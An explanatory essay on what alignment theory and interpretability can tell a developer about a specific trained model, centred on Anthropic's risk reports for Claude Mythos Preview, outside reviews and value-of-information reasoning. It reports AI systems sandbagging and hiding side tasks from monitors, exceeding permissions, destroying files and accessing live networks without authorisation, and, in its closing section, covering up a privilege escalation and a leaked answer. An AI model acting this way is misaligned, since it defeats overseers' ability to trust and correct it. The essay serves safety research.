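# What alignment theory can say about the safety of a particular trained model

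## What is decided about a trained model, and on what evidence today?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act on the aims their developers intend. Most of the work is experimental. Researchers train a model, test it, find something wrong and train it again. Researchers in several more theoretical programs want a general account of what training puts into a model and how the model will behave in situations nobody has tried. The practical test of such an account is what a developer can learn from it about a particular model when deciding what to do with that model.

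A large language model is a neural network, which computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations that depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights in two phases. In pre-training, the network predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of documents, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no settled way of behaving. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer first trains the model on examples of good conduct, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a procedure scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. When the finished model receives an input, it computes a new set of internal numbers, called activations, as it produces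 its answer.

Nobody writes a trained model's behaviour by hand, so there is nowhere to look it up. A developer has all of the model's weights and can record every activation, but still cannot tell from them what the model will do next week.

Misalignment means that a model acts on aims or dispositions that its developers did not intend and would reject. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues collected examples by placing frontier models, the most capable of their time, in simulated high-stakes jobs. Some models covertly changed code, some helped users commit fraud, and some mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. Deceptive alignment is harder to detect than such visible conduct, because the model hides its misalignment by behaving well while its developers train or test it. A related problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing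 it. Even a model without bad aims can spoil a test if it behaves differently when it notices the test.

Both problems weaken black-box tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that short benchmarks also miss behaviour that appears only over long tasks with tools or conflicting instructions. White-box evidence, drawn from a model's weights, activations or training history, might reveal what these tests miss.

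Five research programs offer a theory that could help:

- Interpretability tries to work out from a network's weights and activations what the network is computing.
- Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, studies how the shape of the loss (the error that training drives down) determines which solutions training finds.
- Work on heuristic arguments looks for ways to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, by formal reasoning that falls short of proof.
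- Natural abstractions research asks whether different learners, human and artificial, converge on the same concepts.
- Agent foundations uses the mathematics of decision and logic to study what any goal-directed system must be like.

### The decisions

Developers make decisions about a model from the middle of its training until the day they retire it. They can:

- change the training data or the rewards, which is the cheapest step and the most routine;
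- stop a training run, or roll it back to an earlier saved copy of the weights;
- allow internal use, so that the company's own staff put the model to work, often with access to code and computing power that no customer gets;
- release the model to the public;
- restrict it, by admitting only chosen customers or by blocking some of its abilities;
- withdraw a model that people already use.

For misalignment, a model's internal use may matter more than its release, which public debate tends to focus on. Internal use comes earlier, and a model used inside an AI company can affect the training of its successors.

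### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic's 60-page *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) shows how a developer reasons about the safety of a particular model, in this case Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Anthropic assesses whether the model, working inside an organisation that relies on it, could tamper on its own initiative with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of serious harm later. The assessment excludes honest mistakes and misuse by people. It covers six pathways, including quiet underperformance on safety research, backdoors planted in code, poisoned training data for the next model, and an escape of the model's weights to an outside server.

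For harm to follow, the model must attempt one of these things and the attempt must succeed. Anthropic therefore estimates the two separately, which amounts to treating risk as a product:

risk = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Evidence about alignment bears on the first factor, and evidence about monitoring and security bears on the second. The verdicts are stated in words such as "moderate confidence", with no number for either factor. Anthropic rates every mitigating factor it lists for the six pathways as weak or moderate.

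Some of the evidence on the first factor concerns other models. Anthropic argues that its earlier models were too poor at concealment to hide harmful goals through months of heavy use, including in high-stakes work. If any of them had consistently pursued such goals, signs would have surfaced, and none did. Since Mythos Preview was trained similarly, it probably lacks such goals too. The argument is reasonable but weakens as models improve, and Anthropic gives it less weight than before because the jump in capability from the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. The most explicit mention of white-box evidence is a single sentence here, in which Anthropic says it is "further reassured" by the "limited amount of white-box interpretability-based investigation" it has done on recent models and refers the reader to their system cards (developers'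 reports of the tests done on a model at release).

The training history supplies more. Anthropic sorts the possible sources of misalignment by whether they would leave traces in the post-training data. Rewarding a bad habit directly leaves traces, and so does rewarding a small vice that then spreads into a larger one. Three other sources leave none:

- bad behaviour left over from pre-training;
- a skewed mixture of examples that each look harmless;
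- deceptive alignment.

For the traceable kinds, Anthropic screened its training tasks beforehand and examined the model's attempts at them during training. It tested a key part of the second check on a set of realistic reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The check caught about 90% of these hacks often enough to rate them a severe issue.

Anthropic also looked for training environments that might teach a model to seek power. An early version of Mythos Preview scored each environment out of 100. None scored above 18, and staff manually reviewed all those above 5, as well as the 0.3% where the grading failed. A model's scores for its own training environments are slightly odd evidence, and most of the assurance presumably comes from the manual review. Anthropic also reports that, because of an error, the scoring code had access to the model's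 chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers) in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. This could have taught the model to write reasoning that scores well, but Anthropic does not know whether it did.

The good behaviour is weak evidence of safety unless the model would have struggled to fake it, so Anthropic measured how well Mythos Preview keeps secrets. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model tries to complete a hidden side task during ordinary work. Among attempts with long written reasoning, earlier models did this undetected about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. That rate is low, but Mythos Preview is the first Anthropic model to succeed. The figure could understate its ability, because a model with something to hide might do badly on such a test on purpose. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but it reports one transcript from a different test in which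 Mythos Preview had several suspiciously good solutions to choose from and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

Developers also rely on direct observation of a model's behaviour, in staged scenarios and in real work. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released on essentially every dimension it could measure, but also judged that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Both can be true because people give a more capable model harder jobs and watch it less. The tests found no coherent harmful goals, but they did find a serious problem. The model sometimes took reckless measures to finish hard tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions appeared to hide what they had done. An outside partner placed an early version in the middle of a research project where small acts of sabotage had already begun, and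 found it more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue them.

Anthropic's staff noticed the most worrying early behaviour in their daily use of the model, but the evaluation suite had not shown it. Anthropic responded by adding training environments that provoke and penalise behaviour such as grabbing extra access rights or destroying files to get round an obstacle, so evidence about alignment did change a decision in this case. The company also concedes that it had not known the level of risk when it first allowed internal use.

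Anthropic also values evidence from real use because it treats such use as immune to evaluation awareness, since the model is not being tested. This is the company's main answer to that problem, and it is backed by an experiment that suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test. But ordinary office work includes few of the strange or extreme situations in which a rare disposition might appear, and in the latest of four trial audits, Anthropic's auditors missed the flaw in a test model that the company had deliberately trained to misbehave only under particular conditions.

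### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

That failure fits the distinction between coherent and context-dependent misalignment, on which much of the assessment depends. A coherently misaligned model is, roughly, one agent with bad aims that influence most of what it does, even where its behaviour looks fine. In context-dependent misalignment, the bad behaviour belongs to something like a separate character that only certain inputs bring out, and the model is actually well-behaved everywhere else. Anthropic sees a spectrum between the two and suggests roughly measuring a model's position on it by the fraction of possible inputs that trigger misaligned computation, as judged by someone with perfect interpretability.

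Coherence makes misalignment more dangerous. A model whose bad aims are active nearly everywhere is more likely to act when a very good opportunity arises, and it can combine small steps taken on different occasions. Training will also have punished its visible slips, so a model that is still misaligned afterward is likely to be careful. But coherence also makes misalignment easier to find, since more inputs will expose it. An audit that finds nothing is therefore decent evidence against coherent misalignment but weak evidence against a narrow, context-dependent kind. Anthropic relies on internal use and monitoring for the narrow kind.

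The final inference runs by elimination. Anthropic saw no sign of coherent harmful goals, so one of three things must be true:

1. The model has no unknown dangerous dispositions.
2. It has some and hid them.
3. It has some and nothing in the assessment brought them out clearly enough to notice.

Anthropic discounts the possibility of concealment because of the secret-keeping results. It accepts some risk that the assessment missed a disposition, and says behaviour planted through poisoned data is especially hard to catch. It concludes with moderate confidence that the model has no unknown dispositions that would raise the risk, and rates the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

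Alignment depends heavily on the details of the last stages of training, so Anthropic does not automatically extend the rating to similar later models and expects to redo the analysis for new training runs. A theoretical result that held across training runs would therefore be useful.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's skill at offensive cybersecurity, and gave access to a small set of outside customers. The alignment evidence didn't settle who could use the model, but Anthropic used it to make changes to training and to support letting staff continue to use the model widely.

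### Outside review, and the move to "low"

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had already examined this style of argument, as applied to Opus 4.6, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it objected to several of the steps. It mainly disagreed about how readily the alignment assessment would detect a problem. It expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and it listed some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment.

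METR said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Part of the assurance about releasing the model therefore came from evidence that was only available after its release. METR also complained that Anthropic never specified, even roughly, what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would be compatible or incompatible with dangerous coherent goals. Without this, it is hard to say which test result would have changed the verdict.

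Anthropic has now published four ratings of this risk, under changing names (the earlier documents call it sabotage):

| Published | Models in focus | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in deployment as of summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
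| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Low |

The August assessment, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of that month, is more formal than its predecessors. It rests on eight claims, and the one that carries most of the others is that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long commentary, sets out how the pieces combine. Anthropic divides the risk among misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive, and unknown misalignment that is severe but confined to certain contexts. For each kind it multiplies three quantities, and the total is the sum:

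risk = Σ (p × h × u)

Here p is the probability that this kind of misalignment exists, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic argues qualitatively that at least one factor in each product is small. For example, it considers unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" to exist, but mitigation only "somewhat likely" if it did.

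Mowshowitz accepts the equation as a way to keep track of the terms but doubts that anyone can measure them. He also thinks Anthropic takes too much comfort from the word "context-dependent", since the context might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. He notes that Anthropic concedes that if the claim about covert capabilities is false, many of the other claims fail too.

A further difficulty with the ratings is that Anthropic defines misalignment as a hidden property of a model's internal computation but estimates it almost wholly from behaviour. Its August definition, as Mowshowitz quotes it, counts a computation as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. For that full understanding, Anthropic mentions "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". The April measure of coherence also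 appealed to perfect interpretability.

Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for raising the rating. Mowshowitz thinks the claims taken together still supported "very low", and that Anthropic chose "low" to allow for greater uncertainty. The two accounts are compatible, since the incidents are a good reason for Anthropic to trust its own argument less.

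Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took a series of unauthorised actions on the live network. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards in all of these tests. Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems in earlier system cards but had not foreseen where they would lead.

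In its August ratings, Anthropic also raised its estimate for one category of chemical and biological risk, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Axios reported that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2 and was not broadly slowing its development work.

Outside review of these documents has been useful but rather limited. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in the February report's section on automated research, which is a different risk from misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers the August section on misalignment. The reviewers used only the text of the internal report and called their review relatively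 lightweight. For the Opus 4.6 review, by contrast, Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and shared unpublished material. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review of the August section but made no redactions, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change in the process.

### What the rules require

Anthropic publishes these reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The industry calls this kind of document a safety framework, in which a developer commits in advance to how it will handle dangerous models. For some time the policy applied mostly to misuse by people. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described their assessment as practice for obligations that might come later. In February 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under version 3 of the policy, and said in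 it that it expected to publish one every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's models, including those it runs only internally, and weighs what the models can do against the safeguards around them.

In the reports, Anthropic argues its case and may use any evidence it finds persuasive. It does not need a theorem or white-box measurement to reach its verdict. The written thresholds are also somewhat less firm than they look. Mowshowitz, who mostly praises the reports, says he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He would expect the company to move a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. If he is right, a research result will influence the verdict by persuading the people who write the assessment, whatever the framework says.

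The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Like Anthropic's policy, the Act does not make anything conditional on a theoretical result. But because the state of the art changes, a white-box method that proved itself in practice could become part of what the law requires without any change to its text.

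## When would a research result change the decision?

A developer with a finished model can decide what to do with it now, or find out more first. Decision theory's standard measure of what finding out more is worth is the value of information, the most that a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. For a risk-neutral decision-maker, this equals the expected payoff of choosing with the information minus the expected payoff of choosing without it. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, a study of spending on the Great Barrier Reef, traces the idea to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 work on statistical decisions. Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory".

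Information is worth nothing to someone who would make the same choice whatever it turned out to be. Alignment research is therefore decision-relevant if at least one possible outcome would change the decision about a given model. The research can be worth doing even if that outcome doesn't occur, just as a smoke alarm is worth buying even if it never goes off.

### A worked example

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10, and that releasing a misaligned model also causes a loss of 1,000. Holding the model back is worth 0. If p is the probability that the model is misaligned, then

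expected value of release = 10 − 1,000p

This is positive when p is below 1%, so release is the right decision only when p is below that threshold. The figures are invented, and the threshold depends only on their ratio.

Suppose the developer puts the chance of misalignment at 2%. Release then has an expected value of −10, so the default is to hold. Now suppose a test becomes available that raises an alarm on 90% of misaligned models (its sensitivity) and on 10% of sound ones. Among 10,000 models that all look like this one to the developer, 200 would be misaligned, and the test would clear 20 of them. It would also clear 8,820 of the 9,800 sound models. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 8,840 chance of being misaligned, or about 0.23%, and the developer should release it.

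The general formula is Bayes' rule, with s for the sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate:

P(misaligned | clear) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With a sensitivity of only 50%, the test clears 100 of the 200 misaligned models. A clear result nearly halves the chance of misalignment, to about 1.1%, but that is still above 1%, so the developer should hold the model whatever the result. The test has no value for this decision unless its sensitivity is above about 55%.

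If the developer instead starts at 0.5%, the default is to release the model, and a test that raises no alarm doesn't change that decision. An alarm from the 90% test raises the chance to about 4.3%, so the developer should hold the model back, even though roughly 96% of such alarms are false.

| Chance before the test | Default | Sensitivity | Chance after a clear result | Chance after an alarm | Value of the test |
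|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Hold | 90% | 0.23% | 15.5% | 6.84 |
| 2% | Hold | 50% | 1.1% | 9.3% | 0 |
| 0.5% | Release | 90% | 0.06% | 4.3% | 3.46 |
| 0.5% | Release | 50% | 0.28% | 2.5% | 1.48 |

The 50% test is worthless at a 2% starting chance of misalignment but has some value at 0.5%, because it is easier for a test result to justify stopping a release than permitting one. To stop a release at 0.5%, alarms only have to be about twice as common among misaligned models as among sound ones. To permit a release at 2%, clear results have to be about half as common among misaligned models as among sound ones, so the test must catch most misaligned models.

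Doctors face the same problem with tuberculosis, because they often have to decide whether to treat it without a firm diagnosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews Pauker and Kassirer's approach, which starts from the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. A test can change the decision only if the probability before testing falls within a band around that threshold. If holding a model back takes the place of treatment and the threshold is 1%, their formulas give a band of about 0.11% to 8.3% for the 90% test and about 0.20% to 1.8% for the 50% test. Anthropic's earlier risk reports described risk as "very low", and a reader can't tell from that wording whether a model falls inside either band.

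The threshold is uncertain. De Rooij and colleagues found that the calculated treatment threshold for one form of tuberculosis was around 2–3%, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. The two estimates differ by a factor of about ten, even though doctors have plenty of data on the disease. Nobody has comparable data on the harm from a misaligned model. If the loss in the example were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.1%. With a 2% starting chance, the 90% test could not change the decision, because that would require a sensitivity of about 96%.

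### What a result needs

For a research result to change a decision about an existing model, six conditions must hold:

- The result concerns this model.
- It bears on the behaviour that the decision turns on.
- It comes in time.
- It adds to what black-box tests already show.
- The decider knows how reliable it is when a model conceals its aims.
- Someone is ready to act on it.

Plenty of good research fails the first condition. We can apply a theorem about a class of networks to a particular model only if we can check that the model belongs to the class. If we can't, the theorem may still change general opinion about how risky such models are, but by the same amount for every model.

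Researchers can best meet the second condition by working backward from the decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to start with the decision, then describe the threat, identify the capabilities that matter most to it, and set the level at which each becomes dangerous. In its example, an official has to decide whether to allow a model that might help software developers attack the critical infrastructure they work on. These developers can already program and know the site, so measuring the model's help with either would be pointless. The official needs to know whether the model could help the developers move undetected between computers on the network.

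Gekker and colleagues also want experts to agree on the threshold while they design the test, so that they don't argue about it after seeing the results. Their advice concerns dangerous capabilities, which come in levels that testers can describe. It is harder to set a threshold for misalignment, and METR found that Anthropic had set none in its assessment of Opus 4.6.

Some excellent evidence comes too late to affect a decision. Laboratory culture can confirm tuberculosis, but the results often arrive after the doctor has had to decide. A six-month study of a model's internals cannot inform a release due in six weeks, though it could still support withdrawing the model later. Waiting makes sense when the loss from delay is smaller than the value of the information. In the example, with a starting chance of 2%, that means a loss of less than 6.84.

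The fourth condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the value of two tests together is not the sum of their separate values. Suppose the developer's black-box tests already have 90% sensitivity and 10% false alarms, and a new white-box method has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently. At a 2% starting chance, the white-box method would be worth 6.84 alone but only 0.90 when added to the black-box tests. If it made exactly the same misses and false alarms as the black-box tests, it would add nothing.

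Black-box tests are also getting better. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took anonymised conversations from an earlier model's real use, kept the opening of each, and had a candidate model write the next response. They checked the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimated how often each kind would occur after release. The estimates were informative, and the candidate models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations. A white-box method now has to add to what these tests show, and it can probably add most on behaviour too rare to appear in a sample of past conversations, or in situations that no past user created.

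Where the new method enters the process also matters. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, asks researchers to state whether a test will replace an existing one, follow it as an add-on, or come before it to sort cases. White-box evidence on alignment is mostly an add-on today, so its sensitivity should be measured on misaligned models that have already passed the behavioural tests, which are likely to be the hardest to catch.

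A test's measured error rate can be misleading if some misaligned models conceal their aims. Suppose researchers measure a sensitivity of 90% on misaligned models that hide nothing. If half of all misaligned models conceal their aims, and the test flags only 10% of those, its real sensitivity is 50%. If the chance of misalignment before testing is 2%, that drop takes the test from very useful to worthless, though its published accuracy stays the same. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) studied eight large models and found that all of them, to varying degrees, changed their behaviour when they perceived a safety evaluation. White-box methods have an advantage here in principle, because a model has less obvious control over its activations than over its answers, but researchers still need to measure that advantage.

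Finally, a finding is useful only if it changes what someone does. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about one firm's deployment, where evaluators produced findings every two weeks for five months while the firm changed its production system three times. The firm was probably shorter of capacity to make repairs than of information, although the same pattern would appear if it bundled many fixes into each change. To be ready to act, a frontier developer needs staff who can retrain or restrict the model, and someone with the authority to delay a release because of an alarm that is probably false.

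### Five stages of readiness

Few theoretical results meet all six conditions, so it helps to have a scale for how close a program has come. Medicine has one for diagnostic imaging. Fryback and Thornbury proposed six levels in 1991, running from whether a technique works technically to whether its benefits to society justify its costs, and *Artificial intelligence in radiology* used an adapted version to sort the evidence for 100 commercial AI products. A scale for alignment theory has to start lower, because some researchers are still working out what to measure:

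1. There is no agreed quantity to compute. Given a model's weights, researchers in the program would not agree on what to calculate from them.
2. The program has theorems or estimators, but under assumptions that trained models do not meet, such as random weights or an idealised learner.
3. It has results on small models, or on models that researchers built with a known flaw.
4. A developer or outside group has reported evidence from the method on a frontier model.
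5. Someone has shown that a decision turned on it.

The scale measures distance from use and not scientific quality. Stage 2 work can be much deeper than stage 4 work.

Stages 3 and 4 depend on each other. Researchers can measure sensitivity at stage 3 because they know which models have the flaw. Nobody knows whether a frontier model has it, so the reliability of a clear result there depends on error rates measured in smaller or artificial cases. Those rates may not hold for a flaw that arose naturally in a much more capable model.

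Stage 5 requires evidence about the people making the decision as well as the method. This could be a developer's written record, made beforehand, of what it would do on each outcome, or a credible explanation afterward of what it would otherwise have done. A mention in a system card is not enough. *Beyond Accuracy* (Claeys, Prinzi and Timbrook, 2025) describes a similar gap between accuracy and effect on decisions in infectious-disease medicine, where regulators often approve diagnostic tests on accuracy alone. In one trial across several emergency departments, testing for respiratory viruses cut antibiotic prescribing by about 10% overall, but under the same protocol prescribing did not change in some departments and rose in others.

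### Is the test unfair to basic science?

Many theorists would object to this standard. Basic science rarely changes a particular decision when it is new, and relativity would have counted for little by this standard until engineers found a use for it. Jesse Hoogland (2025) argues in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that preventing disasters with steam engines took a scientific understanding of how they worked, and that AI needs the same.

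Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, has given a more specific defence of theory. Even after developers train to a low loss and discard models that fail safety tests, many possible solutions score equally well. Developers need to know which of these they have, because the solutions can behave differently in new situations. Murfet thinks a fundamental theory, once confirmed by experiments, supports far more conclusions than experiments alone.

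As an example, he cites a 2023 prediction that training would pass through stages in which the loss stays roughly constant while the local learning coefficient falls. The coefficient measures how complex a trained solution is, based on the shape of the loss around it. He and his colleagues later found one such stage in small language models and two in networks trained on a simple regression task. He thinks the purpose of these experiments was to validate the theory and its measuring instrument, and that anyone who judges them only by their findings has missed this.

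A sceptic who debated this with Murfet accepted that the theory had made some correct and non-trivial predictions. The sceptic objected that the experiments covered cases where researchers could have answered the questions without the theory, whereas alignment needs help where they can't. A notable improvement in predicting how models behave, even if it worked only in some cases, would make the sceptic much more confident in the theory. Murfet agreed that the theory had not yet produced practical benefits.

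Jacob Hilton has made a related case for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where he leads research on heuristic arguments. He defends the intermediate goal of developing a formal framework for heuristic arguments well enough that researchers can convincingly apply it to neural networks. He expects such a framework to be useful for something, much as a complete account of a network's mechanisms would be. His case does not rest on ARC's full plan for aligning a powerful model, which has many uncertain steps.

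A critic argued to Hilton that real models learn from real data, so part of the explanation for their behaviour lies in regularities in the world that nobody can derive from the weights. Hilton eventually agreed that no realistic alignment application could avoid this problem. He still thought it would be easier to tackle once the framework existed, though worth some work in parallel. An intermediate goal is more persuasive if its supporters also say what would count against it. One of ARC's researchers does this for one part of the agenda in a 2026 account. The researcher admits that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case of using a network's structure to improve estimates, and writes that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

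Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved toward the sceptics. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team reports giving up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. It now recommends picking a concrete task that stands in for the real goal and trying the simplest methods on it first. It still sees a place for curiosity-driven research, if researchers limit the time they spend on it and eventually check the result against such a task.

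Murfet and Hilton make a reasonable case for funding their work. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, a report from a health-economics task force, explains how the value of information can also help decide whether to gather more evidence. Suppose a program has a 5% chance of producing the 90% test from the example, and developers would use the test on 20 models that each start at a 2% chance of misalignment. In expectation, the program is worth 0.05 × 20 × 6.84, or 6.84, as much as having the test for one model today. A program that will probably fail can easily be worth funding, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide about a model this month.

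### Choices made before training

The objection is strongest for decisions made before a model exists. Before training begins, a developer chooses the data, the rewards and the method of supervising the model. The developer can't yet run the usual tests, so a general result can matter a great deal. If a theory led the developer to a training method that lowered the chance of misalignment from 2% to 0.5%, the expected value of the best choice would rise from 0 to 5 before anyone had inspected the model. The method would be worth using if it cost less than 5.

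Much of alignment already happens through these choices. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most modern alignment techniques work by shaping the distribution of training data, and so affect the model's internal structure only indirectly. The UK AI Security Institute wants research on training dynamics for a similar reason. If researchers could forecast which settings push a model toward harmful behaviour, developers could intervene before causing any harm or spending the money.

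Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, a new nonprofit that seeks grounds for confidence before training starts. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hopes to show developers, by proof or small experiment, that one training algorithm overcomes a particular obstacle and another does not. Developers would then try the better one at full scale.

One of Irving's examples comes from debate, a proposed training method in which two models argue opposite sides and a judge rewards the winner. The hope is that the honest side wins. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested this with human debaters arguing about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. She found and fixed several flaws but could not fix one. A dishonest debater could build an argument so complicated that neither side could locate the error, and the judge would see a plausible case with no rebuttal. Irving says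 that researchers still have no good solution, and that other methods in which models help to supervise models could have the same problem. The finding is a good reason not to rely on simple debate to supervise a very capable model, though it does not help in judging a particular trained model.

Barnes found the flaw by experiment, though, and the mathematical description came afterward. Before training a large model, a developer can also experiment by training two small models differently and comparing them, which takes little compute and is often informative. To change a design choice, a theory must predict something these comparisons would miss, most obviously that a method works on small models but fails on large ones. The developer also needs some reason to trust the prediction at a scale where nobody has checked it. The five stages apply here with little change. A research program reaches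 stage 5 when a developer has trained a frontier model differently because of the program's results.

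## Has reading a model's internals changed a training or release decision?

Interpretability is the only one of the five programs whose results regularly appear in developers' release documents. Anthropic reports that monitoring activations led it to fix some problems during training, and both Anthropic and Google use activations to catch users who ask for dangerous help. But no developer appears to have published a case in which evidence from a model's internals about its aims reversed a decision to release it or let staff use it.

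### Probes, features and steering

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called activations, often several thousand of them. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, because many concepts correspond to directions in that space. For example, the further a point lies along the direction for deception, the more strongly the model is representing deception.

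A probe measures how far along a direction an activation lies. The simplest way to build one is to write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the situation is a test, and record the activations for each group. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it

To score a new activation x, researchers multiply it by v entry by entry and add up the results. A high score means x resembles the first group more than the second. Scoring takes little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway. But a probe responds to everything that differed between the two groups of prompts, which may include more than the intended concept. Researchers also can only build a probe for a concept they have thought of.

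A sparse autoencoder finds directions without a list of concepts to start from. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, the d's are the directions, and the f's measure how strongly each direction is present. For any one token, nearly all the f's are zero. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the use of too many directions. Researchers call each direction a feature and infer its meaning from the texts where it is strongest, so a label such as "concealment" is an interpretation. The dictionary may also lack a feature for the concept that matters.

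Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does. While the model runs, researchers add a multiple of the direction to its activations:

x′ = x + αd

A positive α amplifies the concept and a negative α suppresses it. Steering strongly enough in any direction can disturb a model, so researchers also steer with directions unrelated to the concept and compare the effects.

Anthropic used all three tools on Claude Mythos Preview. It also used an activation verbaliser, which is a model trained to describe activations in ordinary words, though its descriptions can contain invented details.

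### The review before internal use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a decision that evidence from the model's internals could have changed. Staff could start using new versions of earlier models as soon as the tests run during training looked good. Because Mythos Preview was so much more capable, Anthropic first kept it out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments.

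In one of these tests, the team replayed a week of real coding requests from Anthropic's staff. In another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. The team also ran the automated behavioural audit, in which an investigator model tests the new model in many invented scenarios. For the white-box part, the team ran this audit again on a copy of the model after suppressing its internal representations of being tested.

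The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block, and staff began using the model on February 24. Bad results from the steered copy would have reached people who could have kept the block in place, so this evidence met several of the conditions for being relevant to a decision. But in its account of the review, Anthropic does not give a separate result for the steered copy or say what result would have stopped the model from being used. This puts the method at stage 4, because Anthropic used it on a frontier model but has not shown that the decision depended on it.

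The review was among the tests that missed the model's worst early behaviour. Anthropic's explanation is that the investigator model struggles to fake very long working sessions, that the worst actions are rare, and that a small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of real use. Suppressing test awareness does not help with any of these problems. If no scenario leads the model into the kind of session where it misbehaves, the steered copy will look as good as the original.

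Anthropic thought the exercise was worth repeating for future models, with more tests inside real coding tools.

### Evidence about misconduct already seen

In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic's researchers examined the activations in two such cases.

In the first case, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to edit. It found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have by inserting the code into a configuration file, and it designed the code to disable itself afterward. In a code comment, the model gave an innocent reason for this, which was to keep later file comparisons clean. But a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active as the model wrote the line that triggered the exploit, and features for strategic manipulation were active during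 the clean-up. The verbaliser described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

In the second case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests the model did this by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked figure without saying where it came from, and widened the confidence interval around it to avoid suspicion.

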